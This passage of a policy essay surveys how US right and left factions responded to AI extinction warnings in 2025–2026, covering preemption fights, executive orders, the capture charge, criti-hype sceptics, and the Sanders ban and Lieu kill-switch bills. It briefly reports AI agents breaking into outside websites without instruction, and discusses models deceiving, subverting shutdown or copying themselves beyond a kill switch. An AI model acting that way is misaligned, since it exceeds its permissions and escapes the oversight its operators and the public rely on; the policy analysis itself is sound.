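A populist conservative can accept nearly everything Clark wrote and still reach the opposite conclusion, that people who find the AI they build mysterious and frightening should not keep building it. Brad Littlejohn, who advises a socially conservative group on AI policy, told *The American Conservative*, "Even the technology's builders can't tell us where this is going". He compared AI to a runaway train that was already harming children, workers and communities.

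Steve Bannon describes the struggle on the right as between his populist movement and the "broligarchs" of the technology industry. In the interview that NBC News Clone carries, he said that AI companies were "totally out of control" and "have to be confronted", and that someone opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill faces more regulation than they do. He called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing we're dealing with right now". He is as concerned with accountability as with danger, and on a January podcast quoted in CleanTechnica's *What Do Steve Bannon & Bernie Sanders Have In Common*, he blamed working-class people's growing anger on a lack of clarity, transparency and accountability. He calls the society he thinks technology's owners are building "technofeudalism".

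Josh Hawley's case is more religious. On 4 September 2025, the Missouri senator told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that AI served the goals of transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human nature. He objected that "the transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth" (Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). He compared the ambitions of Silicon Valley's "tech barons" with Gilgamesh's quest to cheat death. He also predicted that truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals would lose their jobs to machines while the barons grew richer and more powerful than anyone before them, until America had "a new kind of caste system" (UnHerd, 2025).

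That same evening Trump gave a dinner for technology executives, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seated beside him. *The right's looming war over AI*, an article in the Christian magazine WORLD, describes both events together and notes that Zuckerberg had until recently been a pariah among conservatives. Hawley had just announced a Senate investigation of Meta's treatment of children.

By the following summer Hawley was making AI a test of what the Republican party stands for. On 2 June 2026 he spoke at a gala of American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vance. In the extract that American Compass published, he urged Republicans to be "the party of the worker and the family and the small town". The audience of about 500 included senior members of Vance's staff, according to a report from *The Dispatch* that American Compass reprinted. Hawley did not criticise Trump, but the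 reporter took the speech as an implicit indictment of the vice president's friendships with Silicon Valley investors. Two weeks later Hawley attacked AI "cheerleaders" at the closed-door convention of the Teamsters union, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, is less apocalyptic. He said AI could undercut white-collar jobs, that he didn't think this was a good thing, and that the government should not subsidise it. He has also proposed AI rules for Florida, which gives him a practical reason to object when the federal government tries to stop states from making them.

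The populists can explain why an ordinary family should care about AI without first persuading it that extinction is likely. But *The American Conservative* finds their proposals sometimes vague, especially on labour, a subject it says raises uncomfortable questions for any Republican. Protecting workers from a profitable technology would take taxes, mandates or stronger unions, all of which the party has opposed for decades.

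Hawley has been more specific than most. His op-ed *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026) opens with a council meeting in Festus, Missouri, where hundreds of residents packed a school gymnasium, and his office lists six bills alongside it. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to federal tests before release, including tests for loss of human control. So at least one leading populist has written a bill that responds directly to the gravest safety warnings.

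### Where most elected Republicans stand

*The American Conservative* divides the right into three camps. Its "Skeptics" worry about workers, families and the power of an unaccountable few, and include Hawley, DeSantis and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox. Its techno-optimists, such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, want AI as fast as possible. They are the smallest camp but have the money and the access. The third camp, between these two, is the largest and vaguest, and includes the great majority of elected Republicans. They like business and growth, dislike regulation, and haven't thought much about AI. A few, such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, have tried to balance the competing interests, but the magazine suspects that the typical member is apathetic or ignorant about the issue.

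This middle group usually votes with the optimists and offers the sceptics small concessions. For example, its members ask companies to pay for the electricity their data centres use but won't support laws restricting construction.

Like Saunders, the magazine sorts people by their attitude to AI in general, not by their view of the safety warnings. Its account of the Skeptics' fears leaves out extinction, which fits Bannon badly, since he signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The optimists and the Skeptics also each include people who want the government to take shares in AI companies and people who think this is a terrible idea.

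The middle group is large and has weak opinions, so the side that persuades it wins. So far the optimists have usually done this in the White House, and the populists did it once in the Senate.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of their budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it, after which the measure had no chance of passing.

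The 99–1 vote makes the rebellion look bigger than it was, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The winning coalition also had quite different motives. Few members supported removal because of the risk of extinction. Some wanted to restrain AI, some wanted to protect children or musicians, and the governors wanted to keep their own powers.

Trump tried again without Congress in December. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes his order as protection against "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as DeSantis pointed out, so this one set up a Justice Department team to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and threatened the broadband funding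 of states that had them. It also called for a federal bill that would override state AI laws but leave states free to protect children, the exception Blackburn's allies cared about most.

The following spring the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over a law that requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, even if it is unintended. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil rights division, objected to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". This linked the dispute about states' powers over AI to the older one about race and discrimination, on which Republicans are far more united.

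In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a national AI law. It lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce as topics, with no separate item for catastrophic risk. The outline did not unite Republicans, and Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found those in Congress openly disagreeing about what AI would do to voters and children. According to a later Semafor report on the lobbying, populists like Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything resembling a win, while many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election. Caleb Max, who runs an AI trade association, increasingly thought a deal was "probably not going to happen".

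### From a cancelled ceremony to a task force

The administration's view of the most powerful models began to shift in the spring, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted its release. Officials drafted an order under which labs could voluntarily submit such models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order. Populists also favoured it but wanted to go further. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

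Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when some executives were already on their way to it. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all phoned to object. Sacks had left his post in March but still had influence with the president. According to Kahn, he feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remark that the order had disclaimed any mandatory authority and still "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

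A revised order followed within two weeks. Signed on 2 June, it lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). The review remained voluntary. Hawley gave his American Compass speech a few hours after the signing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads this order and the military memorandum as signs of a more "custodial" attitude from an administration that had given companies a fairly free hand. That seems right about the direction, though the new review period was a third as long as the one Trump had turned down.

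Meanwhile, officials were improvising, and by late June they had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump for his promise to leave AI alone now wanted formal rules, and that some called the improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed.

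Then the incidents with OpenAI's agents alarmed Congress. By late September the company had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, and it cancelled the release of a new model, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). On 29 September Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, including Amodei, whose company Trump had tried to drive out of the government seven months earlier.

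Trump said that day that he would "never stifle" AI, and then signed an accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the main promises. Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). It has no penalties, and the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps. But the signers accepted in the text that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which is further than the industry right had wanted Trump to go in May.

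On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult religious organisations and consumers as well as AI companies. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who led the department's side of the dispute with Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who attended Hawley's speech in June. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

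*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last item puts the question of whether people can control their AI systems on an official White House agenda, 20 months after Vance set AI safety aside in Paris. Not all Republicans had followed the White House, and Senator Moreno scolded Amodei that same month for causing panic.

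### Does the capture charge hold up?

The record on five important measures does not seem to fit the claim that safety warnings are a scheme to crush small competitors. If the claim were true, one would expect the big labs to ask for the same rules, and those rules to fall hardest on small firms.

| Measure | In favour | Against | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
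| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | Google, Meta | Anthropic | States and the people their laws protect |
| California's SB 53 (2025, in force) | Anthropic | Meta; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count instead | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Voluntary 90-day vetting (May 2026, cancelled) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Musk, Zuckerberg | Makers of the most advanced models |
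| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | Anthropic | Many safety advocates | Frontier labs, which would escape some state laws |

The labs disagreed with one another nearly every time, and the costs of the safety rules fell mainly on the largest developers, including Anthropic, which asked for them most often. Sacks's claim about startups therefore poorly describes the laws Anthropic had supported by October 2025. Musk and Zuckerberg, who helped get the vetting order cancelled, were hardly speaking for small companies either, since both run firms that build advanced models.

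The charge is stronger when it concerns Anthropic's large rivals rather than startups. Anthropic published safety plans and tested its models before California required it, so the new duties cost it little. They cost more for a large rival that has spent less on safety, such as Meta, which could benefit Anthropic. SB 1047 also worried developers who release their models for anyone to download, since they cannot control what others do with a copy. Anthropic doesn't have this problem because it sells access to its models without releasing the weights.

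Sacks's fear of licensing also deserves to be taken seriously, because once officials can hold back a model, established companies with good connections may learn to influence those officials. In 2026, however, official discretion worked against Anthropic, the company he had accused. According to Kahn, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to a model that was almost as capable.

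The draft bill of October 2026 is the best evidence the critics have. It combined a high threshold for government action with preemption, so it offered frontier labs relief along with new duties. But startups would also gain from preemption, which doesn't fit the scheme Sacks described. The bill looks more like what an ordinary company would want, which is one predictable set of rules. The executives were asking for the same thing in June.

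The industry right is itself open to the charge of regulatory capture in the textbook sense, in which an industry steers the officials who are supposed to oversee it. Three phone calls from men with money in AI stopped an order that several government departments had spent weeks negotiating. The task force's study of AI risk will come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump filled that council in March, naming Sacks co-chair and giving seats to Huang, Zuckerberg and Andreessen.

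## The left: sceptics of the warnings and those who act on them

Sacks's suspicion that AI companies frighten people to get laws that suit them is also common among left-wing writers who oppose almost everything else he stands for. The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, predicts that doomsday talk will produce protectionist AI laws. He thinks it also makes software seem more capable than it is, makes executives seem less responsible for their own bad choices, and distracts the public from the collapse of federal regulation under Trump.

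Others on the left respond to the same warnings by writing bills. Senator Bernie Sanders shares Bode's low opinion of the industry and calls its leaders "oligarchs", but unlike Bode, he thinks they might be right about their own product.

### Criti-hype

The sceptics call this kind of talk criti-hype, meaning criticism or alarm that accepts and advertises a technology's claimed power. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021, according to Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. He thought critics in academia and journalism were taking technology companies' boasts at face value and merely replacing wonder with horror. Vice, introducing a podcast interview with him, admitted that its own technology desk often did this.

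The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow adopted the word. One of his targets is the idea that Meta can make people buy almost anything, which he calls Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". He argues that people who accuse Meta of controlling minds are repeating what the company tells investors, even though they mean to attack it.

By 2026 the term "criti-hype" was being used against technology companies themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". His accusation is more serious than Vinsel's, because he says executives exaggerate for profit, whereas Vinsel accused critics only of carelessness.

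Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and apply the charge to the whole field. Transformer's essay *The left is missing out on AI*, which attacks their book *The AI Con* (2025), quotes the book's description of AI as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They think AI is harmful, and expect it to "make your job a lot shittier" without being able to do the job. In a February 2026 lecture quoted by Voices of VR, Bender said that neuroscientists use and debate the metaphor of the brain as a computer, while technologists reverse it for publicity and present the computer as a brain. If Bender is right, an extinction warning is the most flattering version of that publicity, because it presents the product as a mind powerful enough to defeat all others.

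Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a more careful argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He grants that the risks can be real, but says the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". In his view, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing could be more powerful than a technology that might end the human race. Buyers who believe AI is that powerful will also believe it can handle routine tasks such as answering emails.

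Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, is less willing to assume the companies are acting in good faith. She says their apocalyptic announcements are based on nothing, and calls them a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. Meanwhile, she says, other people live with pollution from AI data centres, fake nude images and disinformation. She also objects to the announcements' effect on people who believe them. After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon's resignation in September, she received many messages from anxious followers. Some asked what a company would gain by saying that its industry was working towards human extinction, which she thought was a fair question.

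### What the sales-pitch theory predicts

Serazio makes a claim about effects, which could be true even if every executive is sincere. Bode and Tenbarge also make a claim about motives, which is easier to check by looking at who gives the warnings and when.

If the warnings were a sales technique, one would expect them mainly from people with something to sell. The three lab heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Meta's leaders, who had just as much to sell, did not. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence at its launch, but none of the three lab heads did. The sceptics can fairly say that the executives signed the statement that required nothing of them and avoided the one that would have stopped a product. That is a reason to doubt how much the executives are prepared to give up, but it doesn't explain why so many people with nothing to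 gain are worried.

The timing of the 2026 warnings does little to show whether the executives were frightened or trying to sell shares. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings when the September alarm began. But the alarm also followed the Hugging Face break-in and several other incidents, so warnings were likely that autumn either way. Altman also ruled out a listing that year because of safety concerns, which would be an odd decision if the warnings were meant to raise the share price.

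Older warnings are more informative. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A cynic could say he was preparing the market. That is harder to say of Alan Turing, who told an audience in 1951, when there was no industry to promote, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

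AI companies' paid advertisements also fit the theory badly. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertised products organise book clubs, write children's fan letters and help with eulogies. The companies therefore present AI to ordinary customers as useful and friendly. Warnings of extinction might still impress investors, who care more about how big the technology could become.

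Some people who warn about AI have given up jobs or risked losing money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, as *The New York Times* reported that year. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have known that it would. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Bode replies that Coxon had worked there for only four months and had already made a small fortune. That may well be a reason to admire him less, but it doesn't make his resignation an advertisement for Anthropic.

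Serazio's theory can explain all these people, because sincere believers make the best salesmen. But if the theory fits sincere and insincere warnings equally well, it is no reason to disbelieve a warning. It is a good reason to notice who benefits, but people still have to find out whether the danger is real.

It isn't obvious that talk of extinction sells AI, either. Serazio himself calls AI a deeply unpopular technology. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to talk to the public about AI, conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They say that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raise more concern. This evidence is about political engagement, and investors and business customers may react quite differently. Testing the sales claim would mean tracking what those buyers do after a prominent warning,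 and so far the sceptics have relied on the claim being plausible.

### "Zero evidence"

Bode's bluntest objection is that Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" that software was about to kill everyone. Jones makes much the same objection. He says Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10%. Jones complains that journalists repeat such round numbers and seldom ask where they come from. He is right about this. A figure like Hubinger's is an informed person's judgement, not a measurement, and another informed person might say 1%.

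But Bode also describes the warning as a claim that software has become sentient, and the warning doesn't depend on sentience. An agent that breaks into a website does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. OpenAI's agents had already broken into one without anyone telling them to attack it. That is very far from extinction, but it is some evidence that labs can lose control of what their systems do.

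Jones writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. About a week after his essay appeared, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. So there is now some evidence, but it is limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly, and AI that speeds up human researchers is not yet improving itself without them.

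Jones is less dismissive than his title suggests. He calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic" and mentions rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He complains that constant hyperbole leaves people unable to tell a real catastrophe from the run-up to a stock-market listing. These views are compatible with support for a strict safety law.

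### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The sceptics' other main argument is that warnings of doomsday draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Bender and Hanna made it in a 2023 *Scientific American* article whose headline was a call to focus on the real harm AI causes "over the end-of-humanity hype". That June *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that replies to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". As an example of what he thinks the press neglects, Bode links to a report about a lawsuit that accuses a health insurer of using an AI tool with a 90% error rate to push elderly patients out of nursing homes.

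In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract people from the immediate harms of AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

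Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four main groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

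The extinction headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, when concern about those harms should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. The 0.12-point rise could easily be chance, however, once the analysis allows for the large number of comparisons. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

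In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the direction the sceptics would predict. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, and a slightly different correction might have made the result significant. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce. Overall, the study found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

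In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The experiments support that claim, but they measured opinions straight after people had read a handful of headlines, which tells us little about the effect of months of alarming news. They also measured worry, and people can worry about two things at once. The sceptics, however, mostly complain about how newspapers, congressional committees and research funders use their limited space, time and money.

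Legislation offers a rough check on this. The White House's March 2026 outline for a national AI law had no separate item on catastrophic risk, so that concern had hardly displaced present harms. The same month, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of AI data centres, partly to give Congress time to write federal rules, according to Dharna Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In June, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. His bill against superintelligence followed in September. Sanders, at least, added fear of extinction to an agenda about power and money. Bode may still be right about the press that September, since there is no comparable count of the stories that editors dropped to make room for warnings of extinction.

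### From alarm to legislation

Sanders bases his case for a ban on the industry's own statements about itself. On 3 September he wrote on X that if the leaders of the major companies acknowledge they are losing control, "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward" (quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

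This argument doesn't require anyone to like or trust the executives, since a self-interested witness can still make a damaging admission. But it does require the admission to be true, which Bode denies. Sanders also states the admission more strongly than most executives would. Amodei and Pachocki have both warned against continuing at full speed, but neither has said that his company has already lost control of its models in general.

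Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had reacted in the same spirit a year earlier, in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. Murphy wrote on X that AI would destroy us sooner than we think unless regulation became a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. A senator has no easy way to rule that out, because the company that found the attack also sells the model and supports regulation. Murphy has since made a broader case, in essays about AI and human dignity, that does not depend on Anthropic's claims.

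For a while, Democrats seemed to prefer studying the problem. Early in 2026 Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's risks, complained in Common Dreams (2026) that the party had relied on commissions, task forces and studies when the public wanted clear rules. By the autumn, members of Congress had proposed two bills that differed greatly in ambition. Sanders and Casar summarise their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and Broadband Breakfast describes the other in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

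| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat | Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican |
| What it covers | Superintelligence, systems with certain "precursor" traits, and, during the pause, advanced AI | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before |
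| What developers must do | Stop advanced development until a new federal department has written rules, then get approval before release | Keep the ability to shut a system down, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| Who could stop a system | The new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Heaviest penalties | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
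| Status at the start of December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

### The Sanders and Casar ban

The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the usual definition, which requires AI to beat the best humans at virtually everything. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model could therefore qualify by matching ordinary human performance on many tasks, even if it were useless at others. The bill also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The new department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

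The ban also covers AI with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for a law that threatens people with prison. A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to cover today's models, because the department would then supervise the removal of their dangerous abilities. But nobody knows how to remove all capacity for deception from a model that can write fiction or play poker, so the final text would need a threshold. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and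 he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that extinction talk is marketing. Two of them work for companies that might well build what the bill would outlaw. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

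Other people who take the danger seriously did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy, but its domestic pause would not depend on them. Representative Ro Khanna, who doesn't want billionaires deciding what is safe, asked instead for an urgent agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

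The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a new bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. That would be easier to defend than a ban on every system that can deceive someone, though legislators would still have to decide how much AI help with research is too much.

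### Lieu's kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require far less and has a Republican co-sponsor. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring companies to keep a working off switch. After a serious incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company hadn't released. That is a large gap, since a lab's newest and least understood models are usually those it is still testing. Congress could close it by adding a few words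 to cover tests that affect outside systems.

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues more broadly that bills of this kind leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off, and when a shutdown is justified. By December, hospitals, banks and government offices may be running on the same model, and turning it off suddenly could also do harm. A switch helps only while the developer controls every copy that matters, so it would do little about a model that someone had stolen or that had copied itself elsewhere.

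Lieu thinks Congress could pass the bill before the session ends, and calls it "a common sense idea". His prospects will improve in January, when Democrats take control of the House. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Lieu's position on preemption is between the industry's and the states'. He accepts that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress first sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. The FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte and Trahan bill that some safety advocates preferred to Anthropic's draft, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger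 laws, but she had not released the text by the end of the month.

### Is the left missing out?

The quarrel between the two sides of the left became public in February 2026, before any of these bills existed. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) argued that the left as a movement had decided to hate, mock and ignore AI, leaving the debate about what to do with it to the right. His evidence came mostly from intellectuals and their magazines. *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1* had all run articles that described language models as machines that predict or rearrange text without understanding it. Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". A social media post making the same point had more than 70,000 likes.

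Kagan-Kans compares this to the way conservatives used to talk about climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to warm a planet if you don't know how it absorbs infrared radiation. In both cases, he says, people hear a description that makes the mechanism sound trivial and wrongly conclude that its effects must be small.

He is fairly generous in explaining how the left became sceptical. The technology industry spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, which the left-wing policy writer Matt Bruenig considers useless for production. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that newcomers hear executives say their technology might destroy the world, see them build it anyway, and conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that researchers who expected fast progress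 tended to join companies, which have the computers, so those who remained at universities were more sceptical on average. People who trust professors and distrust companies therefore hear mainly from the more sceptical group.

Kagan-Kans also names exceptions, including Sanders and Alex Bores, and he thinks left-of-centre politicians were doing better than left-wing intellectuals. That contrast has held up well, as Sanders, Casar and Lieu all wrote bills within the year, while Bode and Tenbarge were calling the September alarm baseless.

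A historian who commented under the article thought the writer had the wrong academics in mind. The historian wrote that humanities scholars worry less about whether chatbots can do what the companies claim than about students who use them before learning to do the work themselves. The concern about students makes sense only if chatbots can write a passable essay.

### "Fancy autocomplete" and what models can do

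People who call a model "autocomplete" are describing how companies train it, taking a view about meaning, and predicting its ability. These three claims need separate answers.

Describing training as prediction fits pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. The word "just" also suggests that better prediction won't amount to much, but OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics as they got better at predicting unseen text.

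The view about meaning comes from Bender's work in linguistics. She argues that a model trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn what words mean, because nothing connects them to the world. She, Gebru and their co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, giving the idea its best-known image, a bird that talks without knowing what it is saying. In Transformer, Kagan-Kans focuses on the words "in principle". If no achievement could count as understanding, the claim is philosophical and doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail at. Bender is entitled to her definition, but readers who infer from it that AI can't do difficult or dangerous things are mistaken.

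The autocomplete view has failed as a prediction about ability. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and the proof-checking language Lean verified the main result, as GeekRadar reported. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the ones before, so a proof that merely sounded right would have been rejected. The model couldn't have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it. In the autumn of 2025, *N+1* had predicted that AI's progress, which it thought was already slowing, would stall, but three much more capable models came out within weeks.

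The sceptics have a stronger case on reliability. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Most errors were mistakes about what was in an image. A model can evidently settle a famous conjecture and still misread a picture, and the misreading may matter more to someone whose insurance claim depends on an AI tool.

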